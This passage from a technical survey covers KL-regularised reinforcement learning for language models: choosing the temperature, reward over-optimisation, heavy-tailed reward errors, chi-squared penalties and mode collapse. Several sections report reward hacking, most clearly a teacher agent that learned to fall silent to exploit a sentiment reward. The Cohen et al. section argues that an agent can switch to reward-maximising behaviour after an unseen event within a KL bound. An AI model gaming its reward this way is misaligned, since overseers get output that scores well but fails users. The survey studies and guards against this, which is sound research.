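The part with K is the square-root limit that Mroueh proved. The part with M comes from counting the relevant replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other reply, so at best one can find the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and that maximum grows only as the square root of log(2pM). Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the prior can't increase the true reward.

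The test used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prior was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, the average gold reward was computed over 8,192 replies drawn from the prior, each weighted by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. This approximates the tilted target without any training, so optimisation failures can't affect the result.

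For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.1% of the variation in the best gold reward that tilting reached, log M explained 98.8%, and M explained 56%. The difference between the square root of log M and log M was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when label noise flipped a third of the preferences.

These results imply that even a large increase in comparisons justifies only a modestly lower β. Suppose every reply is relevant (p = 1) and the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s, so that KL = s²/(2β²). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 nats. The β at which the KL equals log M then falls from 0.28s to 0.20s, a drop of less than a third for 500 times as many comparisons. Lowering β to 0.1s would take about 5 × 10²¹ comparisons.

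This calculation is only a rough guide. Real reward models generalise from one reply to similar ones, which the theory represents only through p. A pool of 8,192 replies also can't test more than log 8,192 ≈ 9 nats. The formula gives a ceiling that levels off, so it does not predict how fast the gold reward falls when a designer optimises too far.

Even so, other work agrees on the direction of the effect. Aminian and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments with soft best-of-N, that a higher temperature reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

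### Why the KL penalty failed in long reasoning runs

A correct reward does not prevent over-optimisation either. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME24, a held-out set of competition problems, rose and then fell. The model was learning solution patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

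To test whether a KL penalty could prevent the decline, they made the best checkpoint the prior and resumed training from it at several temperatures. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the prior instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

They blame the direction of the penalty. The usual KL(π, p0), or reverse KL, barely penalises a model for dropping replies that the prior would write. The forward KL, KL(p0, π), averages over the prior's texts, so it penalises such losses heavily. Suppose replies with half of the prior's probability have a total probability of only one in a million under the model. The reverse KL is then 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 6.2 nats. In the experiment, raising β shrank the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much more slowly.

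Under a pass-or-fail reward, the target p* keeps the prior's proportions among correct replies at every β, so a model that drops half of them has moved away from the target. But dropping them lowers the training objective by only 0.069 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001, so the objective provides almost no incentive to match the target's variety.

The ARMOR method drops the penalty. For each problem, it samples one correct solution from the prior and adds it to the model's own attempts. It also optimises a weighted average of the model and the prior instead of the model alone.

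| Starting model and test | Best checkpoint before | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME24 | 37.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME25 | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME24 | 37.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME25 | 28.1% | 34.5% |

The AIME24 scores are inflated for every method because the researchers used that test to pick the checkpoints, but AIME25 scores also improved. Adding the prior's solutions was enough to keep training stable. Averaging the two models without those solutions raised peak accuracy, but accuracy eventually collapsed. With another training algorithm, QAE, the gains were smaller and scores on two general knowledge tests fell by 1 to 2 points.

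So the prior protected these runs by supplying correct examples, not through a penalty for diverging from it. Training on those examples resembles supervised learning towards the prior filtered for correctness, which penalises a model for dropping correct solutions.

### Errors with heavy tails

Because the KL divergence is an average, a small KL budget does not limit the increase in any one text's probability. Two nats are enough to raise a reply's probability from one in a million to 18%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how badly this can go wrong when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

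They prove that if rewards under the prior are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward M and any KL budget ε, however small, some model exceeds M while staying within ε of the prior. The proof constructs such a model by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, while preserving the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of the threshold. The average reward rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(r > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

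For example, suppose a reply sampled from the prior has a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. A model that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the prior. A model that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 replies also gains about 15, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL of 150 nats.

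If those scores are errors, the users gain nothing. In the second case, 99,999 of every 100,000 replies are the same as before and the other one is a mistake. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Real replies also have limited length, so the tail can't be strictly heavy. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy tails in two open reward models from around 2023. The scores of 16,000 replies from a Llama 2 chat model looked close to Gaussian. They then searched for adversarial strings of tokens with very high scores. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.4 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These two reward models therefore seem safe from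 this failure, although no search can cover every possible string.

### When light tails are enough

The measured reward is V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent under the prior, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then the target's true quality grows without limit as β goes to 0. This follows from the odds rule, because the tilt factor splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and with independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. So at a given β, the target's true quality is the same as it would be with a perfect reward.

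Error in the reward increases the KL, because the target also moves towards replies with large errors. When the reward is noisy, a developer who adjusts β to keep the KL fixed therefore loses true quality, while one who keeps β fixed does not. If quality and error are Gaussian with equal variance, half of the KL comes from selecting for error.

Independence is a demanding condition because it has to hold even among the few texts with the largest errors, and the single text with the largest error has just one level of quality. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, mediocre replies get noisy scores and all other replies get exact ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre replies with large positive errors, and a very strong tilt selects those.

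Because the tails looked light, they suggest that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A designer can remove the heavy-tail problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range, which also makes the exp(R/β) guarantee apply. But a limit can distort the goal where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

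### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Several researchers propose penalising large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The chi-squared divergence does this by averaging the squared relative change under the prior:

χ²(π, p0) = E over p0 of [(π(y)/p0(y) − 1)²]

In the heavy-tail example, as the errors became rarer and larger, the KL fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 100 million.

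Chi-squared also bounds the effect of reward errors. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, rewrite the average error under the new model as a weighted average over the text that trained the reward model. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the training text

If the reward model's training text came from the prior, the bound shows how much larger the model's error could be under each target than on that text. For a tilt with Gaussian rewards, the factor √(1 + χ²) equals exp(KL), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5s and about 270,000 at β = 0.2s. For a quantilizer the factor is 1/√q, which is 2.7 at a KL of 2 nats, the same KL as the tilt at β = 0.5s. The bound describes the worst case, but by this measure a small β relies on the reward model being almost perfect on the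 prior's text.

A chi-squared penalty also changes the target. Maximising E[r(y)] − β χ²(π, p0) gives

p*(y) = p0(y) × max{0, (r(y) − ν)/(2β)}

where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so an outlier with an enormous score has much less influence. Texts that score below ν get zero probability, as under a hard filter.

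Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when training on a fixed set of preferences. Their alternative, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add the chi-squared divergence. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the good model one hopes to match, not on how well they cover every possible model.

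Most of the experimental evidence for chi-squared here comes from outside language modelling. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested several reinforcement learning environments in which agents can exploit a flawed reward. Penalties on the situations and actions that actually result gave better true rewards in every environment than penalties on how often an agent takes each action in a given situation. Among penalties of the first kind, chi-squared was less sensitive to the size of the coefficient than KL and often achieved a higher true reward. The paper also proves that optimising with this chi-squared penalty improves the true reward.

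### When the prior only imitates people

All these guarantees measure harm relative to the prior, so they assume that the prior rarely does anything terrible. Designers often justify this assumption by pointing out that the prior learned from people who would not behave that way. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to a model of trustworthy people without staying close to the people themselves.

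The difficulty arises because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the prior takes it once in 1,000 times because its training data could not rule it out. The KL of the people from the prior is only 0.001 nats. A trained model that behaves exactly like the prior has a KL of zero from the prior but an infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

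The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable way of predicting what the trusted people will do next. The imitator initially weights each by 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. It then updates the weights as it observes the people's actions.

For any program that predicts the people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened occurs, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If the second program needs Δ extra bits of code, its prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times the first program's. Past data can't change that ratio, because both programs have made identical predictions so far.

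When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A trained agent can switch to that behaviour with a KL penalty of at most about 0.69Δ nats, or 21 nats if Δ is 30 bits. That bound covers everything the agent does from then on, because the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue after the switch. In a long deployment, the reward can easily outweigh this one-off penalty.

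More training data hardly helps. It rules out events that have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complex one that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

A cap on probability ratios would be harder to exploit. If the imitator assigns the behaviour a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise that to at most one in 100 million. But the cap has to apply to the agent's whole course of action, because tenfold increases at each step would compound.

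### The teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. One copy of the model played a student, and they trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as the prior. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. The agent had a built-in KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token episode, or less than 0.08 nats per token.

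The agent learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silence from the teacher also made further silence likely. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish this pattern, then continued the pattern at almost no further KL. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably.

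GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent for a larger share of its turns, even though its KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore check an episode's total KL, since the average per token can be low even when an episode includes a high-KL switch in behavior.

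A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem depends on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but it was simple for other reasons. There were few runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent that had not learned to earn much reward. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and nobody knows how closely a trained network resembles it. After an unusual event, a network might give strange new behaviour much less probability than the ideal imitator would, or much more. The theorem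 matters most for agents that act over long periods and can influence their own reward, and much less for a model that writes one short reply at a time.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious prior as a remedy. It keeps every predictor that is still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible predictors give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The cautious prior gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the agent takes no action and asks a person what to do.

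If one of the plausible predictors correctly describes the trusted people, the cautious prior never gives an action more probability than they do. A model's KL from this prior is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the KL from the prior also limits the KL from the people. The prior gives zero probability to anything the people would never do. This is a stronger version of the veto that each member has in a geometric mixture of priors.

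The requests for help become rarer over time, but a designer still needs people available to answer them. The method also rules out any useful action to which even one plausible predictor gives zero probability, which could keep a very capable system from doing better than the people it learned from. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such a prior for a language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible predictors, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all be wrong in the same way.

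## What happens to variety as the temperature falls?

Models trained at a low temperature often give a narrower range of good answers than the prior did. The target may put nearly all its probability on a few replies, so that even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. In that case, the solution is to change the prior, reward or β. Alternatively, the target may be varied but the model may not have learned to match it, which is a problem to fix with better training.

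### Small reward differences can narrow the target

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common settings define a target with little variety. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the prior and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a temperature of β = 0.1, the target makes the higher-reward reply 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely.

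Suppose a prior gives ten good replies equal probability, and a reward model scores them 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99. Few readers would notice differences this small. The top-scoring reply gets 15% of the target's probability at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 0.01 and 99.995% at β = 0.001.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves only that a KL penalty keeps every reply's probability above zero, though it presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents this kind of collapse.

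When two replies differ in both reward and prior probability, β decides which one is more likely. They are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log p0(y₁) − log p0(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the prior, and a better one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. Under the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. In their runs, the lower-reward output was more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. A designer who wants both outputs therefore has only a narrow range of temperatures to choose from, and a different pair would need a different range.

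### Equally rewarded answers keep the prior's proportions

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the probabilities of the two correct replies in the multiplication example stay at a ratio of 9 to 1 at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that lowering β therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

Lowering β does not reduce variety among correct answers. If the target has little variety among them, so did the prior, perhaps because alignment had narrowed it before the tilt. A trained model that covers fewer correct answers than its prior therefore does not match the target.

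### Why a forward-KL penalty does not fix the target

The forward KL penalises a model heavily for dropping the prior's replies, so it has a reputation for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the target for an objective with a forward-KL penalty:

p*(y) = β p0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two replies have the same reward, their denominators are equal and cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves the prior's odds. In the multiplication example at β = 0.2, this target gives the wrong answer 18%, the common correct reply 74% and the rare one 8%, so the odds between the two correct replies are still 9 to 1.

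This target also concentrates on the highest-reward reply when rewards are unequal. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward, so the denominator for that reply approaches zero. With the ten replies scored from 0.90 to 0.99, the top one gets 74% of the probability at β = 0.01 and 97% at β = 0.001.

GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. The familiar claim that the forward KL covers every good answer is about fitting a model to a given distribution, so it does not automatically hold when the forward KL is a penalty added to a reward. They note that some versions of GRPO may already estimate the forward KL by accident.

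### Evening out the good answers

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. The designer sets a threshold for a good reply. In each batch of samples, the method picks as an anchor z the good reply that is most likely under the prior. Every other good reply y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log p0(z) − log p0(y)]

and replies below the threshold keep their original rewards. The added term exactly cancels the prior's preference for the anchor, so all good replies become equally likely in the target. In the multiplication example at β = 0.2, the common correct reply is the anchor and the rare one gets a reward of 1.44 instead of 1. The target then gives each of them 48% and the wrong answer 3%.

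With a reverse-KL penalty, MARA trains the model as if each good reply had the same reward and prior probability as the anchor. This flattens the prior among good replies, which also removes some of the prior's protection against garbled text. If the reward model wrongly scores a garbled text above the threshold, the target makes that text as likely as the anchor. If followed exactly, the target would also favour answers that can be worded in many ways, including long and rambling ones. Training limits this problem because it only reweights texts that the model writes.

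GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward and β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model already preferred before training. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still used the right format.

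Training also missed its target in this experiment. The target keeps the prior's odds between 1 and 2, so a run that ends up producing only the less common number has moved away from it. The same is true of a run that produces only 1s, unless the prior almost never produced 2.

In the second test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward. They then used a different reward model to score the trained model's replies to new prompts, and separately measured how many distinct kinds of reply it gave.

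| Model | Reward in training | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of reply | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA, which here modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, scored better than RLOO on the second reward model, but the gains in variety were modest. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly differs from RLOO on that measure. The diversity of meaning did not improve.

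The third test was drug discovery, where chemists want many different candidate molecules. MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, depending on the task and the threshold. It did not consistently increase the number of structurally distinct groups, which fell from 67 to 59 in one case. MARA spreads probability over individual outputs, many of which can be close variants of each other.

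### The limit that small temperatures approach

Dymetman examined the pass-or-fail case, in which the target approaches the filtered prior as β falls. If the prior passes with probability A, the forward KL from the filtered prior to the target is

log(1 + ((1 − A)/A) exp(−1/β))

For A = 0.1, the KL from the filtered prior to the target is 0.06 nats at β = 0.2 and 0.0004 nats at β = 0.1, so the two distributions quickly become almost identical as β falls. The reverse KL, from the target to the filtered prior, is infinite at every positive β, because the target gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered prior gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives wrong answers some probability, so it can't be trained by minimising its reverse KL to the filtered prior.

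The difficulty arises when the model cannot represent the target. Training then selects among imperfect models, and the objective ranks one model above another if its pass rate is higher by more than β times its extra KL from the prior. The KL term therefore matters less as β shrinks.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and keeps the prior's proportions among correct outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their KL divergences from the prior are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second model scores higher whenever β is below 0.05/0.78 ≈ 0.064. The filtered prior would score higher than both at a small enough β, but the model may be unable to represent it.

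A language model can easily learn to produce one correct text every time, since it only has to memorise the next token at each step. To reproduce all the correct texts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its choices across the whole text. Dymetman therefore argues that small temperatures push a typical limited model towards a few memorised outputs, though this is a prediction rather than a theorem.

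### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to compute exactly. It has three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and 27 sequences of length three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences pass, and about 35% of samples from the prior do. The trained model is a bigram model, which generates each token based only on the one before it. It can't condition the last token on the first, so it can't represent the filtered prior.

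| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The prior's entropy is about 3.1 nats, and the filtered prior's is about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the model already puts 97% of its probability on three sequences, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. It almost never writes the other six correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered prior.

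Dymetman points out that some bigram models approximate the filtered prior better than the one trained at a very small β. That model's total variation distance from the filtered prior, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.67. The best bigram model he found has a distance of 0.37. But these alternatives make more mistakes. The bigram model with the smallest forward KL from the filtered prior passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the prior, and a total variation distance of 0.37 allows a model to fail up to 37% of the time. A bigram model can't be both accurate and varied here, and a small β favors accuracy.

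Real language models can condition on earlier tokens, so they don't have this limitation. They still can't match some filtered priors, but nobody has measured how much of their lost variety this explains.

### Training can narrow a model that could match its target

Dymetman also trained a model that could see both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered prior exactly. It still collapsed at very small β. Early in training, the reward pushed it so strongly towards a few correct sequences that it got stuck near them. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually.

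Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this kind of narrowing can happen even when rewards are equal. They consider training on reward alone, with a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. A common correct answer receives a larger update than a rare one because the model produces it more often.

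By this equation, the 9 to 1 ratio between the correct replies in the multiplication example grows to about 73 to 1 at 90% accuracy and about 240 to 1 at 99%. The filtered prior would have kept it at 9 to 1.

When correct answers have equal rewards, a KL penalty pulls the odds between them back towards the prior's, and at any positive β the penalised optimum has the prior's ratio. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in describing collapse as inevitable whatever the regularisation. The drift in the odds also slows as wrong answers disappear, because each correct answer's advantage over the average reward shrinks.

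Their fix divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current group of samples. Without a KL penalty, this makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so all correct answers become equally likely. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version found all four. The method requires a way to tell when two samples have the same outcome, which is easy for final answers but harder for essays.

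### Aiming at the filtered prior directly

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered prior as the target and change how training measures the distance to it. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. This differs from adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward, because the forward KL here compares the model with the target instead of the prior.

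In training, each reply earns a score of

(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

capped at 10, where p* is the filtered prior and π is the current model. A wrong reply always scores −1. A correct reply that has become half as likely as it should be scores +1 at α = 0, which pushes its probability back up. At α = 0.999 it scores only 0.0007, so all correct replies count nearly the same, as they do under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

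In one experiment, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, was trained on about 10,000 theorems. It then made 256 attempts to prove each of 200 new theorems.

| Training | Success in one try | Success within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
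| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Training with GRPO and no KL penalty raised single-try success by almost 15 percentage points, but the trained model proved 11 fewer theorems than the prior within 256 tries. It easily proved many theorems that the prior had proved only occasionally, but failed to prove others even with that many tries. On one theorem, it produced the same proof 16 times out of 16.

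A developer can use the α-DPG results to choose a point between these extremes. With many tries, the best setting, α = 0.25, proves only three more theorems than GRPO with β = 0.1, so the evidence for α-DPG over a plain KL penalty is modest, and it comes from one model and one task.

The GRPO runs also show how far a trained model can be from its target. At β = 0.1, the target would prove a theorem 96% of the time even if the prior proved it only once in 1,000 attempts. The trained model succeeded 61% of the time, against 70% with no penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the model was tested on new theorems, but the low success rate at β = 0.1 probably reflects slower training rather than a weak tilt.

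Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the divergence, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. The divergence explains this experiment better, because the filtered prior keeps every theorem that the prior can prove. For graded rewards at very small β, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the target itself is narrow, so matching it more closely would not help. They also show that a flexible enough model can reach the same target with either KL, so the choice of divergence matters only when the model is limited or training stops early.

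Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also report gains from changing the divergence. Their method, DPH-RL, keeps training on samples from the initial model so that the new model still covers the initial model's solutions. It improved both single-try and many-try success in mathematics and database queries. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' result about forward-KL penalties, because such a penalty can leave the correct answers' proportions in the target unchanged and still increase the loss when the model drops some of them.

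### When a KL penalty helps and when it holds a model back

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied variety in a planning task. The model receives a start and a destination in a network of 100 points and must write a valid path between them. The researchers assume that the model chooses each step based only on its current position and destination.

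Without a KL penalty, variety provably keeps shrinking on average even after every path the model writes is correct. Each update makes the path the model just sampled more likely. These changes cancel on average, but some paths become rarer by chance. The model then samples them less often, and eventually only one path remains. The proof applies to basic policy-gradient training, which rewards every correct path. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the reward causes no update when every sample in a group is correct.

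With a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues prove that at a stable point of training, each possible next step k either has probability zero or satisfies

q(k) ∝ q₀(k) exp(P(k)/β)

where q₀(k) is the prior's probability of taking step k and P(k) is the chance that the path will be valid after that step. This is the usual tilt, applied one step at a time. It keeps a rare but valid step from disappearing, which preserves variety if the prior already takes good steps reasonably often.

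The same pull towards the prior can limit how much a weak model improves. Suppose the prior takes the only valid step 0.1% of the time, and this step always leads to success. At β = 1, the trained model takes it only 0.3% of the time, so a weak prior needs a smaller β. If a valid step's probability reaches zero, the model is caught in the sampling trap that Cha and Cho describe.

In experiments with a very small transformer, the model trained without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but ended with only one path per pair. A stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Q-learning with a reward for each step preserved variety without this loss of accuracy, but it teaches the model to score all valid next steps equally instead of keeping the prior's proportions.

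### Is one correct answer enough?

Other correct replies have little direct value to a user who sees only one reply and wants it to be correct. On the Lean theorems, GRPO with β = 0 did 9 percentage points better on a single try than GRPO with β = 0.1. Keeping β high to preserve variety may therefore give that user more wrong answers.

The argument is weaker when a model gets several tries at each problem. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a 50% success rate on a single try. With ten tries at each problem, the first model almost certainly solves both, and the second still solves only one. In the Lean experiment, the untrained prior overtook GRPO at about 16 tries. A proof checker can identify a correct proof automatically, so extra tries are useful whenever the developer can pay for them.

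Variety may also matter when a model gives only one answer to a new problem. In the planning experiment, the model trained without a penalty lost its variety, and further training then lowered its accuracy on unseen pairs, even when it gave only its most likely answer. It had kept one route for each training pair and lost others that might have helped it generalise. The penalty reduced this overfitting but also limited how much test accuracy could improve.

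In creative writing or drug discovery, the goal is a variety of good outputs, and small differences in a learned reward are a poor reason to discard all but one. A designer can keep the variety by giving every output above a threshold the same reward, which preserves the prior's proportions among them at any β. MARA instead makes these outputs equally likely.

For tasks with a checker, the number of tries a developer can run is a practical guide to how much variety to keep. A developer who doesn't know that number in advance might accept a compromise like α-DPG at α = 0.9, which had a single-try success rate 3 points below GRPO's but proved ten more theorems within 256 tries.

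## How do practitioners set the temperature, and what did their tests find?

Most developers let a controller adjust β during training, copy a value from an earlier recipe, or try several values and keep the best. Few derive it from a success rate, a number of tries or an estimate of the reward's errors. Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty.

### Holding the KL at a chosen value

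In early RLHF experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the prior. This made the runs hard to compare, so for some experiments they fixed the KL and let β vary. At each update they computed the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

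and then changed the temperature:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1, and the KL has reached 15 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the KL is 11 nats at the next update, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1% to 0.103. A KL below 10 nats would lower β and let the model move further from the prior. Since β changes by at most 2% at a time, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

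The prior in these experiments was GPT-2, and the task was to continue a book passage by 24 tokens. The KL target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. A KL target doesn't depend on the reward's units, but the amount it allows per token depends on the length of the text, so 10 nats over a 1,000-token reply would allow 0.01 nats per token.

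When developers use a controller, they choose a KL divergence from the prior, and the controller adjusts β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have variance 1 under the prior, so the Gaussian formula gives β ≈ 0.22 for a KL of 10 nats. For summarisation, they instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. By the same formula, the resulting target distributions are 50 and 556 nats from the prior, much further than the controller allowed in the other tasks.

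Some developers combine the controller with a cutoff. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a starting β between 0.2 and 0.4, let a controller adjust it, and discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the prior. In the researchers' experience, larger distances went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

A controller can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with adaptive control started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall midway through training. The model had already moved far from the prior, so the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward.

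A controller can also track the average reward signal instead of the KL. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the log-probability ratio between a teacher and the teacher's own reference model. By the identity behind DPO, this ratio equals the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's temperature, up to a constant. Nobody can observe that temperature, so no single β for the student suits every pair of models. The method adjusts β according to the sign of the average reward signal, aiming to keep the signal balanced.

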